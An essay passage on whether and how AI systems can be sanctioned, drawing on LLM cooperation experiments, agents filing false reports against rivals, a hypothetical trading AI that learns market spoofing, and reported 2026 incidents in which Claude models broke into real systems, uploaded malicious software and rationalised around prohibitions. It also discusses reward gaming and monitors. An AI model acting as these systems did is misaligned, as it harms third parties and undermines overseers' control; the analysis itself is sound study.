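If the models treated a fee as a price and a punishment as condemnation, we might expect them to contribute less when the sanction was called a fee. Three of the four did, but the 7-billion-parameter model contributed most under the fee. Contributions under "punishment" were also at most slightly higher than under the neutral label "deduction". Teo concludes that the labels had no consistent effect and attributes the lower contributions to the sanction's economic cost, but the test can't establish that the cost was responsible because it never varied.

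The experiment has other limits. All the models belong to one family and are small by current standards. When the software couldn't read a model's answer, it recorded no punishment, so the models may have punished more than the data show. The labels named the sanction, whereas the moral names that affected people described the conduct. Nobody seems to have given people and models the same test.

Other models behave similarly. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with twelve publicly downloadable models from several developers. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishing. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.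 But these figures are weak evidence of a model's character, because in a related game, listing the two possible actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

### Rewards, managers and talk

Larger models sometimes cooperate well without punishing much. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025), each game had seven agents and lasted 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Agents who chose the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing the others. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took away 3.

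Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, about as much as people did in a similar experiment. Those people used 1.66 punishments for every reward, but none of the models used more punishments than rewards, and GPT-4o never punished. An agent that cares only about welfare would approve of using rewards instead of punishments, because a reward moves a token from one player to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens.

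Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did worse. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and o1-preview 9.2, and both frequently contributed little or nothing. Versions of o3-mini did somewhat better. These models can presumably work out that keeping tokens earns them more, and the incentive to do so was stronger than in the four-player game because each token contributed returned only 0.23 to its owner if all seven agents were in one group.

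*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent models, all from 2024 or 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3. One of five agents acted as a manager who could reward and punish the others. Grok contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in every case with one. Qwen Plus never contributed without a manager, but did so 56% to 76% of the time with one.

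Seyedin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the manager's power to punish, but only the groups with a manager could send messages. In a separate experiment with no manager, messages alone raised Grok to 95% and Qwen to 62%. Messages may therefore account for most of the improvement.

Groups that mixed different models provide a better comparison, because they could talk both with and without a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen and hardly at all in the one that didn't. Managers seem to help with a stubborn free rider, though they may do so by rewarding as well as punishing. The threshold for cooperation is also low, since giving 1 token out of 20 counts.

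### Punishing an unfair split

In the public goods game, a punisher may hope to influence later behaviour. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a game that almost removes that motive. One player divides 30 points between himself and another. An observer with 10 points can then give up some of them, from 0 to 9 depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The other player gains nothing when she does. The game is anonymous and the players don't meet again, so a welfare-only agent would leave even a greedy divider alone unless it expected punishment to make him treat somebody else better.

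The observers were 1,159 adults and 4,068 simulated agents based on four language models, GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. People punished more often as the split became more unequal and less often as punishing became more expensive. The simulated agents punished more often than people did and were less affected by the cost. The agents' punishment rates rose sharply between an equal split and a 16 to 14 split, then stayed high however unequal the split became.

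People were more likely to punish a worse act, which resembles a judgment of desert. The models behaved more like the warden on the staircase, who checks only whether a passenger is on the right side. But a model that already punishes nearly every split of 16 to 14 has little room to punish a worse one more often. The sanction was also all or nothing, so neither people nor models could choose a milder penalty for a smaller offence.

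Judging by their self-reports, the models appear more resentful than people. For every model except GPT-3.5, ratings of how bad it felt predicted its punishment better than people's ratings predicted theirs. But these ratings are only text, and a model trained on human writing may have learned that people who describe an injustice as upsetting usually punish it.

Liu and colleagues also ran some games without asking for a rating of feelings. Models punished more when they had to report their feelings, and people punished slightly more after reporting their feelings than after solving a maths problem. The divider had kept the same number of points in either case, so his behaviour does not explain the extra punishments.

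## AI agents that report one another: rule enforcement and wrongful removal

In the public goods games, the software showed each player what the others had done, so nobody could get another player punished by lying about him. AI agents on a real platform would often have to rely on one another's reports. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated what happens when some of those reports are false.

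### Marketing, chatbots and fishing

Each agent in the simulations was a language model with a goal, a list of norms and the option of reporting other agents for breaking them. The only sanction was removal, after which an agent earned nothing more. A run lasted up to 15 rounds in one of three settings:

- In the marketing setting, 16 to 64 agents advertised products, and simulated users voted for the posts they liked best. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, banned deceptive claims, for example.
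- In the chatbot setting, pairs of agents answered the same request and simulated users picked the better answer. The norms, adapted from OpenAI's policies, banned harmful content but also required answers to be helpful and accurate.
- In the fishing setting, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake that held 3,000 fish at first. The fish bred between rounds, but if fewer than 100 were left, the fishery collapsed and nobody earned any more. The norms required sustainable fishing and honesty about catches.

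Half of the agents in each run were meant to be compliant and half were not. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the non-compliant agents by further training (fine-tuning) a model on bad advice and insecure computer code, neither of which was related to the three settings or to reporting. They made others by instructing a model to win at all costs, and some of these instructions also encouraged it to misuse reports.

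Ye and Steinhardt first tried a rule that removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports, and the rule removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. In the fishing setting, agents with the same fine-tuning mostly reported real violators. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that an advertiser gains when any rival disappears, whereas a fisher particularly benefits from removing those who overfish. So an agent with little regard for the norms may still help enforce them when doing so serves its interests.

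### Checking reports and scoring reporters

One remedy was to have a small language model check each report against the accused agent's recent actions, and to remove the agent only if the checker found a clear violation. This worked better than the first rule in every condition, but a false accuser could try again in the next round. Another rule also removed the reporter whenever the checker rejected a report. This stops persistent liars, but it also removes a compliant agent that makes a single mistaken report.

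The remaining rules gave each reporter a reputation, which started at 2/3. Each report added the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score against the accused agent, and the checker looked at the case only once that score reached 2/3. A newcomer's report was enough to start a check, but an agent with a bad record needed others to report the same target. A rejected report lowered the reporter's reputation but did not lead to the reporter's removal.

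If the checker has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, the simplest version is:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

The trouble is that an agent can keep a good reputation by mixing false reports with enough true ones. Ye and Steinhardt's preferred version makes each false report count for more than the last:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + ... + f))

The first false report adds 3 to the bottom of the fraction, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. For an agent with five valid reports and three false ones, the results are:

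| How false reports count | Reputation |
|---|---|
| Once each | 7/11, or 0.64 |
| Three times each | 7/17, or 0.41 |
| Three times each, with escalation | 7/26, or 0.27 |

Two reporters with a reputation of 0.64 can start a check together. With a reputation of 0.27, it takes three.

To compare the rules, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of violators removed (the true positive rate) and the share of compliant agents removed (the false positive rate). They combined the two into a score on which 1 is no better than removing agents at random. These are the scores with fine-tuned agents:

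| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove rejected reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Simple reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Escalating reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Ye and Steinhardt tested four kinds of non-compliant agent in each of the three settings, making 12 conditions. The escalating rule came first or second in 11 of them. Removing rejected reporters did best in all three settings when agents had explicit instructions to abuse the system, because many agents were then lying. But it did worse than chance among the fine-tuned chatbots.

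These results come from a simplified world in which agents are either good or bad and nobody tries to fool the checker. The scores also depend on another language model, which judged afterwards whether each agent had broken a norm. Its verdicts matched a more capable judge's for 81% to 89% of the agents. An agent that broke a norm even once counted as a violator for the whole run, so its removal would count as a success even if it resulted from a baseless report ten rounds later.

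### Innocence without moral wrong

True and false positive rates only make sense if there is a fact about who broke a norm. Otherwise, there would be no difference between a correct removal and a mistaken one. But breaking the norm need not be morally wrong. The reputation formula would work equally well for enforcing a taboo on eating a harmless berry. In the chatbot setting, an agent could be removed for giving inaccurate information, just as it could for helping with a crime.

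A coordination-rule agent could therefore run the whole system. It would try to spare compliant agents because the rule is to remove violators, and it would see a mistaken removal as a misapplication of the rule.

A designer who cares only about the system's output needs a reason other than innocence to spare compliant agents. A marketing platform, for example, might have 32 compliant agents and 32 violators. In each round, each compliant agent adds 2 units of value for users and each violator destroys 3.

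| Policy | Compliant agents left | Violators left | Value per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nobody | 32 | 32 | −32 |
| Cautious rule | 24 | 8 | +24 |
| Aggressive rule | 18 | 2 | +30 |
| Remove everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designer will choose the aggressive rule, even though it wrongly removes 14 agents and the cautious rule wrongly removes only 8. Like the sheriff who frames an innocent man, the designer treats harm to an innocent as a loss that a larger gain can outweigh. The loss is even smaller if the platform can replace a removed agent with a fresh copy.

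### Whether mistaken removals weaken the threat

Rawls thought that punishing innocent people would weaken deterrence, and economists have made the point more precise. *In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) credits Png with showing in 1986 that wrongful convictions make obeying the law less worthwhile. If a platform removes 60% of violators and 10% of compliant agents, complying lowers an agent's risk of removal by 50 percentage points. If the platform still removes 60% of violators but also removes 30% of compliant agents, complying lowers the risk by only 30 points. Deterrence is then as weak as if the platform removed only 40% of violators and 10% of compliant agents.

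In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) ran an experiment in which people could steal from one another. Punishing the innocent and letting thieves off both weakened deterrence, but raising the chance of wrongful punishment weakened it more than an equal rise in the chance of letting thieves off, mainly because people dislike risk.

*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* also mentions an objection by Lando, who argued that mistakes about a criminal's identity don't weaken deterrence. Presumably his reasoning is that the police might mistake someone for a burglar whether or not he burgles houses, so he can't reduce that risk by obeying the law. A rival's false report is similar, because it may come whether or not the accused agent complies. But an agent can be removed only once, so false reports can still weaken deterrence. Suppose they remove half of all agents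 regardless of compliance, and breaking the norms gives the others a 40% chance of removal. A violator's total risk is then 70%, compared with 50% for an agent that complies. Complying reduces the risk by 20 points, instead of the 40 it would without false reports.

It is unclear how much this matters for AI agents. The agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations saw a list of banned agents but got no direct feedback about who had reported whom, and the scores measured removals, not whether the remaining agents behaved better. In *Deliberative Curation*, a proposal for governing knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, Johnson (2026) points out that many agents remember nothing from one interaction to the next. A sanction can still limit the damage such an agent does, but the agent can't learn from it.

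Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) argue that the cost of punishment justifies a bias against wrongful convictions. The state must pay to imprison an innocent person, whereas a mistaken acquittal at least saves that expense. Blocking a program's account costs almost nothing, so this argument gives little reason to protect compliant agents from wrongful removal.

The designer might do better to make violations harder to commit, as the council did when it installed a bollard instead of fining drivers. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight arrangements, including sanctions and a complaints procedure, in a simulated market where 18 AI traders could take goods without delivering their own. The most resilient was mediation, in which neutral software could carry out both sides of a trade. Under mediation, traders designed to disrupt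 the market reduced honest traders' gains by at most 13.3%.

### Whom a mistaken removal wrongs

Removing a program that has no interests can't wrong it. In the simulations, an agent's reward was only a number, and losing it gave no one an obvious reason to complain. If some AI systems have interests, an agent that cares only about welfare would have to count those interests.

On a real platform, an agent usually works for somebody. Suppose a potter sells bowls through a marketing agent that follows every norm, and a competitor's agent gets it removed with a false report. She loses her income, and choosing a more scrupulous agent wouldn't have helped. She can make the same complaint as the man whom the sheriff framed, especially if the platform could easily have checked the report. A welfare-only agent would count her lost income, but it would let the removal stand if correcting such mistakes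 would hurt other people more than the removal hurt her.

Milder sanctions would make mistakes less harmful to her. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that when one agent reports another, someone must verify the breach before other agents restrict their dealings with the offender. Under this proposal, the restriction should be proportionate to the breach and end once the offender has remedied it. In the simulated market of *Institutional AI* (2026), a firm that was losing all its profits to penalties could regain its standing through several rounds of good conduct. Ye and Steinhardt suggest temporary suspension as an alternative to removal, but warn that milder penalties may give agents less reason to comply.

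The platform also has to know whose agent did what. *How to Count AIs* (2026) warns that people who can't tell AI agents apart may attribute one agent's action to the person behind another. If the potter and her competitor use copies of the same model, banning the model would punish her for her competitor's lie.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate lies

Two agents might each have five valid reports and three false ones. The first might have misread jokes as deceptive advertising, while the second invented charges against a rival. The escalating formula gives both a reputation of 0.27, because it depends only on whether the checker confirmed each report.

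Over many reports, the formula gives even honest agents a low reputation if they make occasional mistakes. Ye and Steinhardt prove that if an agent keeps making false reports at any steady rate, however low, its reputation approaches zero. An honest agent that is wrong one time in ten has a reputation of 2/3 after 20 reports, the same as a newcomer's. After 100 reports, its reputation is 92/258, or 0.36, although 90 of the reports were correct. The simplest formula would give it 0.89.

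Laws for human reporters are more forgiving of honest mistakes. The European Union (2019) protects whistleblowers who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, even if it was false, but not those who knowingly lied. A whistleblower's motives are irrelevant, so an employee who reports real fraud because she hates her manager is still protected. Prighter's *Article 23* reproduces a rule that online platforms must temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often submit manifestly unfounded ones. The platform has to warn them first and assess each case individually.

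Johnson's proposal similarly distinguishes malfunction from hostile intent in AI agents. Random errors suggest a malfunction, so the system temporarily reduces the agent's voting weight without counting the errors towards heavier sanctions. Systematic errors suggest hostile intent and lead to warnings, restrictions and eventually a ban. Johnson's simulation never tested these sanctions, so nobody knows how well the distinction would work.

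A designer who cares only about output has good reason to distinguish mistaken reporters from lying ones. A clearer definition of deception might correct the agent that misreads jokes, but it would only help the liar write more convincing reports. A reporter's knowledge and intent, the usual elements of culpability, help predict what it will do next, but they are hard to observe. The model that later judged Ye and Steinhardt's agents read their written reasoning as well as their actions, partly to capture intent. The checker that decided on removals saw only the actions, as a real platform probably would.

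Here the designer uses culpability only as evidence of how an agent will behave in the future. If the liar's only rival leaves the platform, the liar no longer has a motive to lie, and the designer will start trusting it again. The designer will go on ignoring the honest agent as long as it keeps misreading jokes. Someone who cared about culpability for its own sake could also ignore the honest agent's reports, but would still blame the liar for its past lies.

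Johnson's treatment of malfunctions is similarly practical. If nobody repairs a faulty agent in time, it faces the ordinary sanctions, although it is no more to blame than before. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes penalties that increase with the system's confidence that a violation occurred. That is a sensible way to manage risk, but a court would be wrong to halve a prison sentence because it was only half sure of the defendant's guilt.

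The designer may also care about the intentions of the people who deploy the agents. Ye and Steinhardt call agents with aggressive instructions intentional bad actors and fine-tuned ones unintentional, referring to the deployer's intention. A company that told its agent to win by any means knew what it was asking for, but one that trained its agent on flawed data may not know that the agent files false reports, and a warning might be enough to make it fix the problem.

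## The AI trading system that breaks the law: whether it can be punished

Removing a dishonest agent from a platform works even if the agent can't foresee its removal, but some legal scholars want sanctions that AI systems would take into account when choosing what to do. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) develop this idea in *‘Hard AI Crime’* with a hypothetical trading system. A company tells the system to make as much profit as possible and lets it choose its methods. The system learns that it earns more by spoofing, which means placing large orders that it intends to cancel, so that other traders misjudge the market.

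Spoofing is a crime when people do it. In 2010 Navinder Sarao used a trading program to spoof US markets and set off a crash, and the authorities traced the orders back to him. In the hypothetical case of the AI trading system, nobody at the company intended the manipulation or could reasonably have foreseen it. Nerantzi and Sartor call this a hard AI crime, an act that would be an intentional crime if a person did it, but for which no person is criminally responsible.

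### Making manipulation unprofitable

Suppose lawful trading earns the system 2 units and manipulation earns it 10. Manipulation has a 20% chance of detection, and detection would damage the owner's reputation by 2 units. On average, manipulation still earns 9.6, so the system manipulates. Nerantzi and Sartor then add a penalty of 100. The table also includes a penalty of 30 for comparison.

| | Not detected (80%) | Detected (20%) | Average result |
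|---|---|---|---|
| Trade lawfully | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Manipulate, no legal penalty | 10 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Manipulate, penalty of 30 | 10 | −22 | 3.6 |
| Manipulate, penalty of 100 | 10 | −92 | −10.4 |

With a penalty of 30, manipulation still has a higher expected return than lawful trading, even after allowing for the risk of being penalised. Lawful trading becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds 38. Becker's official would set the fine according to the harm and let the most profitable offences go ahead. But Nerantzi and Sartor want to prevent all market manipulation, so they follow the American judge Richard Posner, who held that a criminal sanction should cancel the offender's gain.

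None of this requires guilt. The system must be able to predict the results of its actions, compare them and choose manipulation as a means to profit, which Nerantzi and Sartor think is enough for intention. It doesn't have to understand that manipulation is wrong. They accept two common objections to punishing people as a deterrent, that people don't calculate so carefully and that they have a right not to be used as mere instruments of deterrence. But they think neither objection applies to a machine that engineers built to calculate and that has no moral rights. Hegel's complaint that threatening people with punishment is like raising a stick at a dog also doesn't apply if the machine has no dignity.

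### What a price leaves out

A system that only weighs penalties against gains has no reason to obey the law when the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. If the chance of detection fell from 20% to 5%, manipulation would earn 4.9 on average even with the penalty of 100. Nerantzi and Sartor assume that the system can predict the chance of detection but can't change it. A capable trading system might be able to lower that chance by hiding its orders, and it would gain more from doing so if the penalty were larger.

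Another difficulty is that the penalty does not deter very profitable crimes. With the penalty of 100 and a 20% chance of detection, the system will manipulate the market whenever doing so earns more than 22.4. Nerantzi and Sartor see some advantage in leaving room for exceptions, because the law sometimes excuses an offence committed in an emergency, and a very large benefit may be a rough sign of one. They admit that the sign is imperfect, and it seems nearly useless for a trading system, because the system's gains reflect its owner's profit rather than anyone's need.

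The law also forbids manipulation, however much someone is willing to pay. The system can represent that prohibition only as a number, and an investor who lost her savings might reasonably feel that the number doesn't capture her complaint. Nerantzi and Sartor agree that a sanction of this kind is not, strictly speaking, a punishment. They propose a separate regime of such sanctions alongside criminal law, which would still apply to people.

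It's also uncertain how many AI systems calculate like this. Nerantzi and Sartor wrote in 2024 that such systems were still rare. In Teo's public goods games, the option to punish made language models contribute less, which suggests that penalties may be a poor way to steer them.

### Training penalties, shutdown, sanctions and condemnation

People say that developers "punish" AI systems when they mean quite different things.

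| Response | How it is supposed to work | Whether the system must foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative training reward | It changes the system so that similar acts become less likely | No |
| Correction or shutdown | It removes the fault, or stops the system | No |
| Foreseeable sanction | It gives the system a reason to choose differently | Yes |
| Condemnation | It declares that the act was wrong | No |

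A negative training reward is a low score that a training program gives to an output before adjusting the system to produce fewer outputs like it. Clumsy but lawful trades also get low scores, so a low score doesn't imply an offence. Even if engineers reserved a special penalty for illegal trades, it would be a punishment only if it were in some sense bad for the system.

Correction can work without a penalty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview in February 2026 because the model had begun to game its rewards. Engineers went back to a saved copy that hadn't yet learned the habit, changed the training tasks and resumed training. It would be odd to say that they had punished the saved copy, which had done nothing wrong, and they only stopped using the discarded version.

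Shutdown is harder to classify because it can be a precaution or a punishment, depending on its purpose. According to Virtualization Review (2026), OpenAI deactivated a research prototype and restricted access to it after an incident involving the model in July 2026. That looks like a precaution. If a court ordered the same shutdown as a sentence for an offence, it would be closer to punishment.

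The fine for spoofing comes closest to Flew's standard case, because people with legal authority impose it for an offence. But the company pays it, so it's doubtful whether the fine falls on the offender, and even more doubtful whether it leaves the system worse off.

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, try to answer the doubt about whether a machine that feels nothing can be punished. Hart's version of the definition requires only consequences "normally considered unpleasant", so a prisoner who wants to be in prison, as the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik did for political reasons, is still being punished. Perhaps an unfeeling machine is a similar exception. However, Breivik lost his liberty whether he minded or not, so this reply works only if a machine also has something to lose.

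Abbott and Sarch suggest that being switched off might be bad for a program in a thin sense. The British philosopher Philippa Foot thought that things can go well or badly in this sense for a plant, given how plants of its kind live. Feinberg denied that plants have interests of their own, because he thought interests require some awareness. Abbott and Sarch don't settle the question. But if the thin sense were enough, pulling up a weed for spreading into the wrong bed would begin to look like punishment, which is a reason not to rely on that sense.

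Their stronger suggestion is to separate conviction from punishment. A court could convict an AI system, and so condemn what it did, without claiming to make it suffer. They argue that an AI could be culpable in a limited legal sense if it could take human interests into account but acted as if they didn't matter. Courts already reason like this about a corporation that learns its waste is seeping into a town's water and carries on as before.

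A conviction might reassure the investor that the state takes her loss seriously, but the state could also do that by declaring the trades unlawful and compensating her. If it convicted the system, the state would also be claiming that the system failed to respect her, which is hard to believe of a program that was never capable of respect. Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI would be coherent but not justified, because less disruptive reforms would achieve nearly as much.

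### The Claude intrusions of 2026

Real cases are less clear-cut than the trading example. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model's task was to find hidden information on a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did because someone had configured the tests wrongly.

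In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used a password or similar credential leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it judged that the models had behaved in two misaligned ways. They had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they had been reckless, meaning willing to risk harm to finish a task. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the evidence, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger hints that the internet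 was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable.

A human defendant who sincerely thought he was in a simulation would have a good excuse, like the man who bought a banned radio by mistake, but a much weaker one if he had talked himself into that belief. Courts have trouble telling these defendants apart. Anthropic had similar trouble with its model Claude, and acknowledged that its claims about what Claude believed were too strong to base on what Claude had written.

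Anthropic responded by changing the models and their surroundings. It paused some tests and training, built monitors that block an attempted escape and end the task, added similar scenarios to its pre-release tests, and gave the independent evaluator METR wide access to investigate. It also expanded training on tasks that cannot be completed legitimately, where the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake.

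In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These models differ in many ways, so the results don't show which change helped. A comparison of two versions trained from the same midpoint is better evidence. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the version with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 and the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1.

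Correction of this sort doesn't need a culprit, and a threatened fine would probably have done less. A model that concludes the internet is simulated is likely to conclude that the fine is simulated too. A model's reasoning can also make detection less likely. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. Penalizing a model in training whenever a monitor catches it may also teach it to avoid the monitor. Anthropic modified the monitor it uses in training to avoid encouraging this.

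### If nobody deserves the blame

After an intrusion or a market crash, people may want somebody to suffer for it even if nobody is culpable. The legal philosopher John Danaher called this mismatch the "retribution gap" in 2016. He argued that people strongly tend to look for someone to blame, that robots are unsuitable targets, and that the humans behind them will often be innocent. One danger is that an angry public will demand a scapegoat.

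The gap may not be an injustice, even to a retributivist, because, as Nerantzi and Sartor point out, no culpable agent unjustifiably escapes punishment. They prefer to call it a deterrence gap, since the law is failing to prevent harm that it could prevent. An agent that cares only about welfare would agree. But it might also approve of punishing a scapegoat, as in the sheriff's case.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, discusses liability gaps more generally in *AI and the Law* (2025). It points out that many of the legal problems arise partly because AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. But as Huq explains in a survey of the debate, the Commission doesn't think a gap alone justifies changing the law. If a robot injures a child even though its maker took every reasonable precaution, the maker may not be liable, but the law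 already leaves many accidents without a liable person. Reformers have to show that a gap defeats the purposes of civil or criminal liability.

In another of the Commission's examples, an AI system makes false statements to investors without any of the company's employees knowing. The company may escape conviction, because the offence requires knowledge or recklessness. This case seems more troubling than the robot's accident, since a company could benefit from knowing as little as possible about what its systems do.

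### Four ways to bring AI under the law

*How to Count AIs* proposes giving AI systems something to lose through registered "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own and AI systems would run. Each could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Whatever goals the AI managers have, they need resources to pursue them, so they would avoid breaches that might lead a court to take those resources away. The argument doesn't depend on whether the managers are conscious.

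This would make the trading system's penalty of 100 a real loss of trading capital instead of a number in a formula. But a corporation with only 20 units can't lose 100, the same problem Becker's official had with poor offenders. Huq reports that the legal scholar Robert Rhee considers insurance and special funds for such cases. These would help the victims, but if an insurer paid the whole fine, the system would have less reason to avoid being fined.

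*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) takes a more flexible approach. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate, so an AI could be open to sanctions without having a vote. The proposal is modeled on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind other companies. The paper describes a hypothetical program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner. If the program did harm, a court could seize its capital or "arrest" its software.

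Arresting a ship is useful even though nobody thinks the ship did wrong, but a program is harder to detain because someone may have copied it elsewhere. Giving an AI legal personality could also backfire. The Law Commission worries that it might shield developers from responsibility, and Abbott and Sarch fear that an AI given only duties would gradually acquire rights.

Leibo and colleagues go further and describe moral talk as a form of social sanctioning that people use for norms they consider especially important and widely applicable. As with Mill's account of wrongness, anyone who accepts this description can't justify a sanction merely by saying that the AI acted wrongly.

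The third approach holds only people and companies liable. This is close to current English law. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce that an AI system can't be legally responsible for harm, although people and businesses that use it can be. A project at the Max Planck Institute holds that AI agents can be deterred but not punished, and that the only people who could be punished are those who fail to build in a mechanism for obeying the law or who delegate carelessly. Abbott and Sarch would require companies to name a Responsible Person, who would commit a crime by neglecting the legal duties of that role.

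Such a person can understand the duty, has a chance to fulfil it and can answer for failing to. A company that took every precaution is a harder case. Abbott and Sarch reject making it a crime to build a system that might do serious harm nobody could specify, since such a law would probably have made the internet's early developers criminals. Civil liability without fault seems easier to defend, because the company chose to run the system and kept the profits, and making it pay compensation doesn't brand it as a criminal.

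The fourth proposal is to design AI that follows the law for some reason other than the penalty. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, calls this legal alignment, which includes respecting legal values as well as complying with rules. Nerantzi and Sartor describe a simpler machine that rules out any action the law prohibits before it compares profits. If it applied the rule correctly, it would refuse to spoof however unlikely it was to be caught. They still recommend designing sanctions for machines that weigh penalties against profits, partly because civil law sometimes lets people break a contract and pay for the loss, which a machine that never broke a rule couldn't do. They also consider a hybrid that would treat the gravest crimes as forbidden and weigh the penalties for the rest against the profits.

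Nerantzi and Sartor compare their calculating machine to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only for what it will do to him. Hart replied to Holmes that the law should be at least as concerned with a "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone tells him what that is. A law-following machine would resemble the puzzled man. It would also be a coordination-rule agent, which could obey a ban on whistling as faithfully as a ban on fraud.

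A machine that treats the law as a constraint may still interpret it dishonestly. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model got around a prohibition by reasoning that publishing a package to a registry didn't count as attacking it. A machine that understood why price-fixing harms customers might be better at recognising an excuse, but in another Anthropic test, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices even though it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

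### Whether the machine is owed a chance to comply

Scanlon's demand for a fair opportunity to avoid punishment rests on people's reasons for wanting a choice. If nothing can go well or badly for the trading system, it has no such reasons, so fining it for something it couldn't avoid isn't unfair to it, though the fine would be useless as a deterrent. The company's owners, however, have a claim to that opportunity because the money is theirs.

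Abbott and Sarch take a similar view of strict liability. They quote Duff's objection that strict liability imposes burdens people had no fair opportunity to avoid and, worse, portrays innocent people as wrongdoers. In their view, neither part of this objection applies to an AI without morally important interests. They add that if AIs could feel pleasure and pain, as many animals can, it would seem unfair to make them suffer greatly just to deter others.

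In that case, the instructions for the intrusion tests would matter morally. They falsely stated that Claude had no internet access, and they didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. A person sanctioned after such instructions could say that nobody had told him where to stop. Anthropic now asks testers to check that a task can be solved, to specify what is off limits, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access. These rules are sensible engineering even if the machine feels nothing, but if it could suffer from a sanction, it would also be owed them.

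Training penalties would be harder to defend. Bentham complained that English judges made law the way people make it for a dog, waiting until it does something they dislike and then beating it. A system that learns through negative rewards often discovers a rule only by breaking it, perhaps thousands of times. If each low score hurt, a developer who cared only about welfare would add up the pain and look for a gentler method, such as rewarding good conduct, but would continue the penalties if the benefits were large enough. Under Scanlon's theory, the developer would also have to justify the penalties to the system itself and explain why nobody could have warned it first.

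Even if the system could suffer, it might not be appropriate to condemn it. A dog can suffer, and its owner owes it decent treatment, but people don't think it commits a crime when it steals food. To blame the trading system for spoofing, people would need a reason to think it could understand what it owed other traders, and the ability to feel pain wouldn't be one.
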